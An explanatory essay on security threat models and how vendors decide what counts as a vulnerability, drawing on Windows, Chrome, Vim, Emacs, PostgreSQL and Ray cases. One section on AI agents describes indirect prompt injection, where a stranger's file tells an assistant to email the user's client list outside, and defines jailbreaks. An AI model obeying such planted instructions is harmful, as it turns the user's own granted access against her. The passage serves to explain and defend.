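# The boundary of security threat models in software and AI assistants

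## What is a threat model, and what makes a flaw a vulnerability?

A threat model is a statement of what a system protects, against which attackers, and under which assumptions. Software makers write threat models, or at least have them in mind, because no product withstands every attack and they must decide which failures they will take responsibility for. When an outsider reports that a program did something harmful, the maker checks whether the threat model covers that harm. If it does, the flaw is a vulnerability and the maker will usually fix it. If it doesn't, the maker may close the report without a fix, even though the harm is just as real. For decades, disputes over these decisions concerned operating systems, browsers and office programs. They now also concern AI assistants that run commands and send email for their users, often after the user has clicked a button to allow it.

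Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for engineers who write Internet standards, used the term more narrowly, for the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has. They wrote that a threat model should identify the threats that concern the designers and explicitly rule out others. Their model of the Internet assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network between two computers, enough to read, delete or forge any message, but has not broken into either computer. They made the second assumption because it is extraordinarily difficult to protect a conversation when the attacker controls one of the computers. In the textbook *SSL and TLS*, Rescorla argued more generally that designers who never name the attacks they will ignore tend to get stuck trying to counter everything. Exclusions can also become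 outdated, and Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, reexamined what the 2003 guide had put in and out of scope.

### A file from a stranger

Suppose a bookkeeper receives an email from a stranger and opens the attached text file in a text editor. The assets are what she stands to lose, including her other documents, her saved passwords and the use of her computer. *Security in Telecommunications and Information Technology* (International Telecommunication Union, 2015) reprints a definition of an asset as "anything of value". The attacker is the sender, whose capabilities include choosing every character in the file, but who has no account on her computer and cannot press her keys. The assumptions are what the editor's maker takes for granted, such as that she got the editor from its real maker and that nobody already controls her operating system.

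The editor runs with all of the bookkeeper's permissions, so it can open, change or delete any file that she can. The contents of the stranger's file should have none of those permissions. A separation like this, between parts of a system with different levels of trust, is a security boundary if the maker commits to enforcing it. Microsoft uses the term in roughly this way in its criteria for fixing flaws in Windows. Others prefer "trust boundary", though Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modelling, wonders whether the two terms differ at all in *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* (Shostack + Friends Blog). The commitment distinguishes a security boundary from defence-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but which makers don't promise will hold. In the bookkeeper's case, the promise is that opening a text file displays the text and runs nothing, which is so obvious that probably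 nobody wrote it down.

In March 2026 that promise failed in Vim, a text editor popular with programmers. The security firm Calif found that opening a prepared file was enough to run an attacker's commands. The flaw involved modelines, which are lines in a file that set the editor's options for it, such as the width of a tab. Vim restricts what a modeline may do, but a hostile one could escape the restriction. The maintainers fixed the flaw immediately. According to their advisory, which Obenour (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, the attack worked with Vim's default settings and only required the victim to open the file.

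Changing a single assumption alters how much that bug matters. Obenour asked whether Vim should ship with modelines switched off, since they were "a huge attack surface", meaning that they expose a lot of code to a stranger's input. Chen (2026), in *Vim tabpanel modeline escape affects Vim < 9.2.0272*, replied that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, already does so. On a Debian machine with default settings, the faulty code may still be installed, but a modeline in a stranger's file can't reach it. Vim's maintainer, Christian Brabandt, thought it was probably time to change the default for everyone. Wheeler (2026) agreed, and conceded that advising people to change their settings doesn't help the many who keep the defaults.

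Calif reported a second flaw of this sort in the editor Emacs, in which the attacker sends a folder containing the file instead of the file alone. Emacs calls on Git, a program that tracks versions of files, and Git reads settings stored in the folder, one of which can make it run a command. Calif says the Emacs maintainers declined to address the problem and attributed it to Git. The makers of another editor, Zed, treated the same Git setting as a vulnerability in Zed. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-44465*, Zed ran an attacker's commands when the user opened a folder in "untrusted mode", and version 0.227.1 fixed it. The name "untrusted mode" comes close to a written promise that the folder's contents will not run, and once a maker has given such a promise, it hardly matters that Git ran the commands.

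A software maker can unintentionally shift the boundary of a threat model by adding a feature. Windows Notepad handled only plain text for most of its life. In 2025 Microsoft added support for Markdown, a simple notation for formatting such as headings and links. Help Net Security's *Windows Notepad Markdown feature opens door to RCE (CVE-2026-20841)* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the company was fixing a flaw that an attacker could exploit by getting a user to click a malicious link in a Markdown file. The new feature had made our bookkeeper's belief that "it's only text" outdated, even though she had done nothing.

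The threat model also includes an assumption about how the bookkeeper behaves. *GNU Emacs* (2026), an advisory from the Linux distribution Gentoo, describes a flaw that required the victim only to open a file. The suggested workaround was to avoid opening untrusted files. That is sensible advice until a fix is available. If it became a permanent assumption of the threat model, this whole class of bug would no longer count as vulnerabilities, even with the code unchanged, because a user who opens only trustworthy files has no attacker in the model.

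### Whose policy?

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system's design, implementation or operation that someone could exploit "to violate the system's security policy". The glossary defines a security policy as a set of rules directing how a system protects its sensitive and critical resources. The CVE Program, which maintains the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, gives a two-part definition in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The first part requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, to expose data, alter it or block access to it). The second part refers to conditions that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

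On either definition, code can be vulnerable only relative to some rule. The word "implicit" matters because few makers of text editors publish a rule about what opening a file may cause, so somebody has to infer it from the manual, custom, and what users expect. The Emacs case depends on which rule is inferred, since nothing in Calif's account suggests that the maintainers doubted the demonstration. If the unwritten rule is that opening a text file runs nothing, Emacs broke it. But Emacs did nothing wrong if the rule allows it to call Git and allows Git to follow its settings, and any complaint then belongs with Git. The first rule is surely closer to what most people expect of a text file, but that expectation is only evidence about the policy, and the maintainers never agreed to the rule.

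Official definitions differ on whether a vulnerability has to violate a security policy. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than fifteen definitions of *vulnerability*, taken from the institute's own publications and others. Several mention a violated security policy and several do not. One requires an error or flaw that causes "unintended behavior", which excludes any feature that works as its makers intended. Another, "the inability to withstand adversity", would cover nearly anything. By contrast, Shirey and CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, both say that vulnerabilities can arise in design. A maker who shows that a feature works as intended has therefore ruled out a vulnerability under one official definition but not under others, and some entries in the CVE catalogue are disputed on this point.

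The CVE Program's rules give the most detail on default settings. The people who issue CVE entries should count a default as a vulnerability if it produces undocumented, surprising or unexpected security behaviour. They may decline to count one that is consistently well documented and widely known. They should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user has made to the settings. Under these rules, modelines as a feature, leaving aside the March bug, could be judged either way in ordinary Vim, where they are a documented default that still surprises people. On Debian, anyone who has modelines switched on has probably done it deliberately, so the rules point towards no vulnerability even though the behaviour is the same.

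### From a report to a verdict

A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the vendor in private. Vim's maintainers take reports through a private mailing list or a private form on GitHub, and they ask reporters to publish nothing until they have dealt with the issue. In Vim's *Commit*, a 2026 change to the reporting rules, they also ask reporters to explain why the behaviour is a security issue and "not just that a bug exists". In effect, the reporter has to name the rule that the behaviour breaks. The vendor then tries to reproduce the behaviour, compares it with the threat model and judges how serious it is. If the vendor accepts the report, the two sides commonly agree to keep the flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix, which is called an embargo, and then set a date for publishing an advisory.

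Some vendors also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports that meet published conditions. The conditions typically specify which products and kinds of flaw qualify.

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue, with an identifier that everyone can use for the same flaw. The Notepad flaw's entry, MITRE's *CVE 2026 20841* (2026), names the product, classifies the weakness as command injection (the program treats an attacker's text as part of a command), describes the result as an attacker running code locally, and links to Microsoft's advisory. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the entries, and many of these authorities are vendors cataloguing flaws in their own products.

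Under the CVE Program's rules, the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, must get the first chance to issue an entry. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides one does, it must direct another authority to issue the entry. If the flaw is still private and the vendor sees no vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure. Authorities that cannot reach a clear decision should lean towards issuing. When a supplier says a vulnerability exists, other authorities should agree, but there is no matching rule that they should accept a supplier's denial.

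Vendors reject reports with a few stock phrases that mean different things. "Won't fix" means the vendor has decided not to repair the behaviour. It may agree that the behaviour is a security flaw but judge the repair too costly, or the product too old. "By design" means the vendor intended the behaviour, whether or not that was a good choice. "Out of scope" means the report falls outside what the vendor has undertaken to treat or reward as a security report, which may reflect a considered threat model or just a limited budget. Readers tend to take all three to mean "not a vulnerability", which is a stronger claim than any of them.

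Whether a flaw is a vulnerability, whether it will be fixed and whether reporting it earns a bounty are separate questions in practice. The CVE Program wants entries for vulnerabilities whether or not a fix is available, including those in products that will never receive another one. Microsoft's criteria for Windows list separately whether the company intends to fix a type of flaw and whether it pays a bounty for it. By default, Microsoft issues no security update for a bypass of a defence-in-depth feature, but many of those features are covered by active bounty programmes, so it will sometimes pay for a report of a flaw without promising to fix it. "Out of scope for a reward" therefore means only that a researcher won't be paid, and the bookkeeper's files may still be at risk.

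### Assistants that act on text

An agent is an AI assistant that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. A language model proposes the next action, the software around it carries the action out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to summarise the stranger's file and update her accounts. The editor was supposed to treat the file only as text, but an agent is useful because it turns text into action. The agent's developers can build boundaries around the model, such as confining it to one folder or requiring it to ask her before it acts. Inside the model, though, her request and the stranger's file arrive in much the same form, with no equivalent of the separation between a document and a program.

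Agents often get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic released in 2024. An MCP server is a program that gives an assistant tools or data, such as access to a calendar or a company database. Despite the name, it may run on the user's own computer with the user's permissions. It also supplies written descriptions of its tools, which become part of the model's input. The server's author can therefore influence the agent through both code and wording, so a user who adds a server also adds its author to the threat model, whether trusted or not.

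A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own content rules, for instance by giving weapon-making instructions that its makers trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, and any victims are likely to be other people. The user's own files are in no particular danger. The editor example has no real counterpart to this, since the bookkeeper wasn't trying to get anything past her own editor.

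Indirect prompt injection works like the stranger's file in the earlier example. Someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the assistant reads. The file might contain a sentence asking the assistant to email the user's client list to an outside address. If the assistant complies, it uses access that she legitimately gave it to benefit someone she never authorised. People confuse injections with jailbreaks because both work through wording, but in an injection the user is the victim. There may also be no faulty line of code. That does not by itself rule out a CVE entry, because the CVE Program forbids its authorities to decide whether to issue one based solely on the type of technology, including artificial intelligence. The authorities still need a policy that the behaviour violates.

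If the client list does leak, the bookkeeper and the agent's maker can disagree about three things. The first is whether the maker undertakes to stop a stranger's words from steering the agent or leaves the bookkeeper to watch for that. The second is whether the harm is excusable if every component worked as its makers intended. The third, which is a question about consent as much as software, is whether she accepted the loss of her client list when she asked for the summary, may have added the server, and perhaps clicked a button to confirm that she trusted the folder.

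## How do software makers decide which attacks count?

Microsoft and the developers of Google's Chrome browser both publish the rules they use to sort security reports, so outsiders can check which attacks count. Microsoft mostly uses lists, while Chrome's developers answer frequently asked questions. Both base their rules on a comparison between what an attacker could do before the alleged exploit and what the attacker can do after it.

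### Microsoft's lists

Microsoft published the first version of its criteria for Windows in September 2018. Nate Warfield, of the company's Security Response Center, wrote that Microsoft had released a draft that June and used researchers' feedback to make it clearer. Warfield expected the criteria to be a "living document".

Microsoft asks whether a reported flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough for servicing, which means a security update or official guidance for supported versions of Windows. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to act where that is commercially reasonable. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider the flaw for the next version. It reserves the right to make exceptions in either case.

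Microsoft lists ten security boundaries and gives each a short goal. The user boundary, for example, is meant to stop one user from reading or tampering with another's data without authorisation. The kernel boundary keeps ordinary programs away from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and every other program. Anything not on the list is by default not a boundary. Microsoft also names three non-boundaries that people often mistake for boundaries: the step from administrator to kernel, membership of the group that manages virtual machines, and Windows Server Containers, which keep programs apart but share a single kernel.

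Microsoft makes the same commitment for some security features as it does for boundaries. For example, BitLocker encrypts the disk, and Microsoft intends to fix any serious way of getting at the data while the computer is off. It makes no such commitment for defence-in-depth features, such as User Account Control (UAC), which asks for approval before a program makes system-wide changes, and Mark of the Web, a label on downloaded files that prompts other programs to handle them with caution. Microsoft offers no bounty for bypassing either one. It reasons that a bypass poses no direct risk, since the attacker must also break a boundary or trick the user.

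### Three reports put to the test

Suppose the bookkeeper shares a computer with a colleague, and a researcher finds that the colleague's ordinary account can open her files. The user boundary exists to prevent this, so the answer to the first question is yes, and Microsoft will aim to issue an update if the flaw is severe enough. The answer would be no if she had put the files in a folder that everyone on the computer can read. The boundary is meant to prevent only unauthorised access, and she would have authorised this access, perhaps without realising.

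Next, a researcher finds that someone logged in as an administrator can make a faulty driver run code inside the kernel. This fails the first question, so Microsoft doesn't consider its severity, even though it sounds worse than reading a few files. Microsoft treats administrators as part of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that its security depends on. Administrators can already switch off security features and uninstall security updates.

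In the third report, a program is running in an administrator's account. UAC keeps the program's rights low until the user approves more, but the researcher has found a way to get full rights without a prompt. Microsoft intends UAC to prevent unwanted system-wide changes without an administrator's consent, and the technique defeats that goal. But Microsoft treats UAC as a defence-in-depth feature, so by default it does not issue an update. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, points to a public collection of 81 such techniques. Microsoft has closed some of them in major updates without officially acknowledging it, and bypasses that show no prompt still exist on the latest version of Windows 11.

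The second and third verdicts each look reasonable, but together they leave a gap. A program with ordinary rights in an administrator's account can bypass UAC, which is not a boundary, and then enter the kernel, which is not a boundary for an administrator. The program then controls the machine, and Microsoft is not obliged to act on either step. The same escalation from an ordinary user's account is a vulnerability. Calif's *Dark Elevator* describes a flaw, listed as a CVE, that gave a normal user full system privileges without any consent prompt.

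### Chrome and the attacker who is already inside

Chrome's developers exclude what they call physically-local attacks from their threat model. The *Chrome Security FAQ* describes the attacker as someone who has logged into your device as you, or who can run software with your account's privileges. Such a person can replace Chrome's program files, change its settings and read any data the account owns. The developers argue that no application could offer a serious guarantee against this. They exclude attacks through infected machines for the same reason, because malicious code running as you "can do anything you can do", even if the attacker is far away.

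The exclusion covers only powers the attacker already has. If someone can use Chrome or its updater to gain more privileges than their account started with, Chromium's developers may accept the report as a vulnerability.

Microsoft's Edge browser encrypts the passwords it stores. According to Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, people often report that they can read their own saved passwords from the disk. The Edge team answers that the encryption is mainly a deterrent and not a hard security boundary, because any ordinary program the user runs can get inside the browser's process and collect the passwords there. The team blames the operating system, since most desktop systems separate one user's programs from each other very loosely. Excluding this attack would be harder to defend on a system that separated them better.

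Enterprise policies are rules that an employer imposes on the browser, for instance by forcing it to install an extension. If an employee bypasses one, the employee is the supposed attacker and the employer is the victim. Chromium's developers generally don't treat such a bypass as a security bug, because it is one more action by the local user. They make an exception for ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, where the browser is more deeply integrated with the system beneath it and can provide stronger guarantees, so a bypass may still count. The employer's loss could be the same on both systems, so the distinction depends on how well the system can enforce the policy rather than on the size of the harm.

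The developers also limit employers' power. On a fully managed computer, the administrator may see and change anything. If an employee signs into a work profile on her own laptop, the employer should control only that profile unless she consents to more.

Chrome's developers stretch the idea of consent in one part of the FAQ. Antivirus products and company monitoring tools can read encrypted web traffic if someone has installed a special certificate on the computer. Chrome allows this, and the developers justify it partly by assuming that you consented to the interception when you allowed the certificate. Yet they also note that the certificate may have arrived with an antivirus program, or when an administrator set up the machine, so you may never have heard of it. Their other reason is much better and doesn't depend on consent: anyone who can add such a certificate could also change Chrome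 itself.

### The airtight hatchway

*No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (jpluimers, 2025), a blog post about such reports, traces the nickname for this kind of argument to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In the novel, two characters are about to be thrown out of a spaceship, and one has an escape plan that requires being on the far side of a sealed door. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than thirty years, used the nickname as the title of a long series of posts about reports that Microsoft rejected.

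In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, Raymond Chen (2026) discussed a claim that an attacker could disable two security features by editing certain settings. Only administrators can edit those settings, which exist so that they can set the security policy. Chen compared the report to calling a lock insecure because you can open the door from the inside. Such reports are so common that he wrote the post before noticing he had already published one on the same subject.

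Raymond Chen's method is to identify the attacker and the victim, then ask what the exploit gave the attacker. His February 2026 post applies it to a program that would open any file named on its command line. A researcher called this information disclosure. But the person typing the command was also the person whose files the program read, and Windows still checked that person's permissions, so nobody learned anything they weren't entitled to know.

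Let *B* be everything the attacker could do before the alleged exploit and *A* everything the attacker can do after it. The gain is whatever is in *A* but not in *B*. If there is no gain, the component blamed in the report has no vulnerability. If there is a gain, the maker still has to check whether any rule forbade it.

People can easily fill *B* with the wrong person's powers. A reader of the February post commented that the researcher's complaints would all have been justified if the program were a server taking file names from the network. The code could be identical, but the file names would come from a stranger who had no right to the files. Similarly, the bookkeeper's AI agent can already read her client list, so it gains nothing by opening it. But if a stranger's text caused the agent to open the list and send it away, *B* should be what the stranger could already do, which was almost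 nothing.

Researchers sometimes object that an attack's starting point is realistic. One told Microsoft that administrator rights are trivial to obtain and that nearly all malware gets them early on. Raymond Chen replied in 2020 that this doesn't matter, because an administrator can disable any defence the program might have and could do the damage without the program. His reply is a good defence of the program but a weaker one of Windows, because one reason administrator rights are easy to obtain is that Microsoft doesn't promise to fix UAC bypasses.

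The test also helps to assign blame. A researcher reported that an attacker who could change a value in a program's memory could take over the program, and demonstrated it by giving himself full access to that memory. Raymond Chen (2024) answered that the real vulnerability would be the flaw that let the attacker write to that memory. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* (2026), a software maintainer who goes by defnull complains that AI tools now produce many reports of this sort. One assumed that an attacker had stolen the secret key that protects a website's cookies, then listed what the attacker could do with it. Defnull recommends removing the assumed breach from a report and judging what remains.

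A report rejected as a vulnerability can still lead to a fix. In a 2010 post, Raymond Chen said that a kernel flaw only administrators could trigger was a bug that needed fixing, though not as a security matter. In a 2013 post, he thanked a researcher for finding a file that could force a restart, and said Microsoft would fix the bug. He didn't call it a vulnerability because only administrators could create the file. Defnull would also fix a bug that makes another common bug much more damaging, but usually without a CVE.

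### What the comparison misses

The test is most convincing when the attacker already controls everything and so has nothing left to gain. But many attackers control only part of a system, and calling them "already inside" can obscure how much. For instance, an administrator of one computer is not an administrator of the whole company network, so Raymond Chen (2024) was interested in a report of a way to get from the first level of access to the second.

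In a subtler case, the Edge browser temporarily used the Downloads folder for an installer. Websites are normally allowed to make a browser save files there, and some programs load helper files from the folder they start in, so a website that could only save a file might get it to run. The Microsoft team that handles such reports rejects most claims about planted files, but it agreed that this one had merit. It attributed the bug to Edge's use of the Downloads folder, not to the website's ability to save a file there.

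The comparison also ignores time. An attacker who has administrator rights today may lose them tomorrow if the owner notices and cleans the machine. Microsoft's criteria partly account for this. The company commits to defending Secure Boot, which lets only authorised code run before Windows starts, and malicious code at that stage can be very hard to remove. It also commits to preventing an attacker with administrator rights from exporting certain protected cryptographic keys. The attacker can presumably still use such a key while in control of the computer, but a copy would keep working after the attacker lost access. Exporting the key therefore benefits the attacker even if it allows nothing new on the first day.

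Stealth is harder to account for. Suppose malicious code could get full rights either by showing the bookkeeper a prompt that she would probably accept or by a method that shows her nothing. Both give the code the same powers, but only the prompt gives her a chance to stop the attack or remember it later. Security researcher Joanna Rutkowska raised a related problem in *UAC – The Good and The Bad* (2007). Windows Vista restricted its web browser so that an attacker who took it over could change very little, but the attacker could still read the user's documents and send them away. Rutkowska pointed out that antivirus software would find nothing afterward, because the attack left no infection. Microsoft had designed the restriction to block changes and allow reading, and she suspected that the company cared most about the malware that shows up in statistics.

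A defender of the test could reply that detection is a job for monitoring software, not for each component. That reply is fair when a report blames an unrelated program, as in most of Raymond Chen's examples, but it doesn't help much when the failed component was meant to alert the user.

### The prompt that looked like a boundary

UAC is the best-documented case of people relying on a protection that its maker did not guarantee. Before Windows Vista went on general sale in January 2007, most people used Windows as administrators all the time, so any program they ran had full control. UAC lets an administrator's programs run with ordinary rights until the user approves more, a step Microsoft calls elevation. *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, a 2009 article by Mark Russinovich, one of Microsoft's most senior engineers, notes that the first account on a new Vista or Windows 7 computer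 works this way by default.

Russinovich had set out Microsoft's position in February 2007, in *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*. He defined a security boundary as a wall that code and data cannot pass unless a security policy authorises it. Elevation doesn't meet that definition, so possible attacks on it, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs". He later explained that Microsoft had initially wanted a true boundary in Vista but gave it up because it would have made Windows too awkward to use and broken too many existing programs. A program with full rights still shares an account, settings and a desktop with the user's other programs, which can exploit what they share.

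This limits what a user's approval can achieve. Russinovich wrote in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* that the prompt identifies the program that will receive full rights, but not what the program will do with them. If malware is already in the bookkeeper's account, it may be able to influence an installer she approves. She could read the prompt carefully, recognise the publisher and still give an attacker control of her computer. For people who wanted a real boundary, he recommended an ordinary account for daily work and a separate one for administration. He also warned that malware can steal or delete all of a user's data without administrator rights.

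Rutkowska called UAC the most important security mechanism in Vista and had little patience with people who found its prompts annoying. But she objected that Vista always ran every installer it recognised with full rights, so anyone who wanted a free Tetris game had to let its installer load drivers into the kernel or not install it at all. According to HITB's *Joanna Rutkowska flags severe design flaw in Vista UAC* (2007), she then learned from Microsoft officials that the arrangement didn't count as a security mechanism. She had also found that a restricted program could send keystrokes to a window with full rights. Softpedia reported that she asked whether Vista's security model was a big joke, and that Russinovich answered that the bug was not a vulnerability.

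Microsoft had given people reasons to expect more of UAC. *Windows 7 UAC whitelist*, a critic's page, quotes Microsoft's UAC blog calling it "a core security feature". After talking to Russinovich, kurtsh (2007) wrote in *Mark's Advice to Windows Vista users on Security & Access Elevation* that Microsoft had bundled four technologies under one name to show how hard it was working against malware, then marketed the bundle heavily. Russinovich conceded that the prompt "looks and smells like a security feature". Softpedia reported him saying that even people who worked on security at Microsoft believed the company was making guarantees about it and were disturbed to learn otherwise.

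Russinovich had a strong practical case for shipping UAC even though it could be bypassed. Without an easy way to approve individual programs, most people would have kept using full rights for everything, and developers would have kept writing programs that needed them. But that doesn't settle whether a bypass is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's definition includes violations of an implicit security policy, and a permission prompt that a company blog calls a core security feature is decent evidence of such a policy. An article for IT professionals describing elevation as a convenience can't do much to correct what ordinary users have concluded from the prompt.

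Some defence-in-depth features do receive security fixes in practice. Automox's February 2026 podcast covered two flaws, both with CVE entries, that let downloaded files run without the usual warning, which is closely tied to Mark of the Web.

### Boundaries that moved

Microsoft has since tried to turn elevation into the boundary it once gave up. Its Administrator Protection feature runs approved programs in a separate hidden account, so they no longer share files and settings with the user's other software. Users must also authorise every administrative operation, according to Microsoft's documentation, whereas Windows 7 began approving some of its own components silently. Microsoft invited a Project Zero researcher to look for weaknesses before release and promised to fix what he found. He found nine ways around the feature, and Microsoft had fixed them all by February 2026, according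 to Project Zero (2026).

The researcher had known for years about the behaviour behind one of the nine, but he never reported it because UAC was not a security boundary and he saw no point. The behaviour was hard to exploit under UAC, but the new feature made exploiting it practical. When a company excludes a kind of attack, researchers may therefore not report the weaknesses they find until the company changes its mind.

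Microsoft disabled Administrator Protection in December 2025 because of a compatibility problem, the same kind of problem that had ended the original plan. By June 2026, a bypass of the feature had received a CVE entry. STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the bypass "Important" and issued an official fix. By default, Microsoft would not have rated or fixed a UAC bypass with the same result.

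Chrome's developers had to change their threat model in 2018, after researchers disclosed Spectre. Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early, and Spectre uses traces of those guesses to read memory that should be off limits. Before Spectre, Chrome could load pages from different websites into one process and rely on checks inside it to keep them apart. *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* concludes that Chrome must now assume a web page can read everything in its own process, which an attacker previously needed a bug to do.

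Chrome's developers chose Site Isolation, which puts different websites into separate processes, as their main defense against Spectre. They estimated that it would use about 10% more memory, and more on many Android phones. They considered asking users to approve the functions that make Spectre easier to exploit, but worried that users would start ignoring warnings and that the risk would be hard to explain accurately and clearly. They excluded attacks in which a page reads the memory of other processes. They left preventing those to the makers of the processor and the operating system, because a browser can do nothing if those layers fail.

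Chrome's promise to users that one website can't read another's data had not changed, but in August 2019 Chromium's developers added fingerprinting to their threat model. In fingerprinting, websites recognise a browser by its particular combination of characteristics. The developers' long-term goal is to limit how much identifying information each site can collect. Although fingerprinting is now in the threat model, they still class it as a privacy bug and not a vulnerability, so reports about it earn no security reward.

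Microsoft has both narrowed and widened its list. It added the administrator-to-kernel exclusion in January 2019, four months after first publishing the criteria, although Raymond Chen had been rejecting such reports since at least 2010. In October 2024 it extended the kernel boundary to the Secure Kernel, a small second kernel isolated from the main one, and added a boundary around programs that the Secure Kernel protects. The administrator exclusion applies only to the main kernel.

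In May 2026 Microsoft added protections for keys and credentials, including the promise about administrators and exported keys. It could make this promise because it had built a part of Windows that administrators don't control. Before that, administrators could switch off any defence, so the usual argument was that defending against them was pointless.

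## Can software that works as designed still be vulnerable?

A maker who closes a vulnerability report as "by design" could mean that the code does what its specification requires, that software built to that specification won't expose people to attackers, or that users knew about the risk because the manual described it. Only the first claim follows from the words "works as designed". Engineers can correctly implement a dangerous design, and they can document the danger in a manual that the people at risk never read.

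The CVE Program's current rules allow the authorities that issue its entries to treat changes over time as new vulnerabilities. One of its examples is an encryption method that faster computers can now break. Another is a protocol that sends everything unencrypted, which engineers used to accept and now mostly don't. In both cases, the code may be unchanged and still match its specification.

The program also has a rule for cases where many products can be vulnerable because they rely on the same feature or follow the same standard. If the feature or standard can be used securely, authorities must issue a separate entry for each product known to be vulnerable. If it cannot, they must issue one entry for all of them, which in effect places the blame on the specification. This rule helps with the dispute over whether Emacs or Git was to blame for the hostile folder. If the Emacs maintainers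 could fix the problem on their side, as Zed's makers did, the rule supports treating it as a vulnerability in Emacs, whether or not Git is also at fault.

### PostgreSQL's COPY PROGRAM

The COPY command in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, moves data between a table and a file. Version 9.3 added a variant called COPY PROGRAM, which replaces the file with a program run on the server, so anyone allowed to use it can run commands on the machine. PostgreSQL reserves it for superusers, who have full control of the database, and for users granted a special role. In 2019 the security firm Trustwave described the feature as a vulnerability, and it became CVE-2019-9193.

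In *CVE-2019-9193* (2019), the PostgreSQL Global Development Group rejected the vulnerability entry with that number because, by design, no security boundary exists between a database superuser and the operating-system account that runs the server. This is why the developers don't allow the server to run as the machine's administrator, to limit the damage a superuser can do. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, added on a mailing list that the project could hardly offer some of its other features if it tried to maintain such a boundary. He meant the "untrusted" programming languages, which let superusers add code that PostgreSQL does not confine.

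The project's security team had told Trustwave all this before publication, according to Magnus Hagander's *When a vulnerability is not a vulnerability* (2019). Hagander makes the same comparison that Raymond Chen applies to Windows reports. A superuser can already read and write any file that the server's account can, and can fairly easily use that access to run commands. COPY PROGRAM makes this more convenient but adds no power, much as an administrator of a Windows machine gains no power by entering the kernel.

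Hagander conceded points that were not in the official statement. He wrote that a vulnerability certainly exists in a "non-trivial number" of PostgreSQL installations, because their owners have given superuser rights to people or applications that shouldn't have them. An attacker who takes over such an application gets the superuser's powers, and therefore access to the operating system account that runs the server. He also thought the documentation needed work. The manual's page on COPY explained the danger, but it was not explicitly mentioned on the page about creating users, which an administrator might consult when deciding whether to make someone a superuser.

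One reader, Cassondra Foesch, objected that a notorious flaw in WMF, a Windows image format, had also been documented and working as designed, yet was fixed. She argued that a security hole is still a security hole "even if you put a lampshade on it in the documentation". Hagander replied that Linux distributions still include an all-powerful administrator account, although everyone knows what harm it can do. Foesch is right in principle, since documenting a danger doesn't remove it. But the WMF flaw gave power to strangers who could get someone to view an image, whereas COPY PROGRAM is available to people who already have that power.

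Hagander had advised everyone to stop superusers from logging in remotely, but another reader, Michael Banck, understood that a PostgreSQL recovery tool needed remote superuser logins. Hagander thought the tool would work with fewer rights, though he hadn't tested it. Ordinary administrators can't have found the advice easy to follow if experts were unsure how to do it.

In a note added on 9 April 2019 to LevelBlue's *Authenticated Arbitrary Command Execution on PostgreSQL 9.3 > Latest* (2019), the reporters said they had applied to retract the entry after talking to the PostgreSQL community. The entry is still public. GCVE (2019), another catalogue, lists it with the tag "disputed" and a last update in November 2024. PostgreSQL's developers have kept the command.

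The dispute also affected people outside it. A user named Abhijit Rajwade asked the PostgreSQL developers to fix CVE-2019-9193 because a scanning tool had rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. The tool had flagged the file for PostgreSQL's Java driver, which applications use to connect to a database. COPY PROGRAM runs on the server, so replacing the driver would have had no effect on it.

### Ray's open door

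Ray, made by Anyscale, spreads AI computing jobs over a group of machines called a cluster. It runs programs that users send through its job interface. For years Ray had no built-in way to check who sent them, so anyone who could reach the interface over the network could run code on the cluster. In 2023 this received the identifier CVE-2023-48022, also with a severity of 9.8. Anyscale fixed four other flaws from the same period, but TechTarget reports that the company called this one a feature that needed no fix.

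According to the US National Vulnerability Database's page *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, Anyscale considers the report irrelevant because its documentation states that Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. Anyscale draws the security boundary around the whole cluster, so whoever runs the network is responsible for keeping strangers out. The company did see some value in authentication as defence in depth and planned to add it.

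Anyscale can't argue, as PostgreSQL's developers could, that the attacker already had the power they gained. Someone who reaches an exposed Ray cluster starts with a network connection and ends up controlling the machines. Anyscale's defence depends entirely on the assumption that no stranger can reach the interface. Researchers at the security firm Oligo found that attackers were widely exploiting the missing check, in a campaign the researchers named ShadowRay. They warned that it could expose organisations' sensitive data and let intruders take over their computing power. The attacks show that many of Anyscale's customers weren't running Ray in the conditions that its promise required, though they don't prove that Anyscale broke that promise.

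Anyscale has since partly changed the design. From version 2.52.0, customers can require a token, a secret that a program must present before Ray will accept its jobs, but the requirement was off by default. In November 2025 the security company VulnCheck issued another entry for that default, noting that Anyscale planned to switch the requirement on in a future release. Six days later VulnCheck withdrew the entry at MITRE's request because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), it had not identified a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". It also conflicted with the existing entry from 2023.

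The 2023 entry is still marked as disputed and rated 9.8 in OSV's copy, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which was last modified in October 2026. It also still describes the token as something customers can choose.

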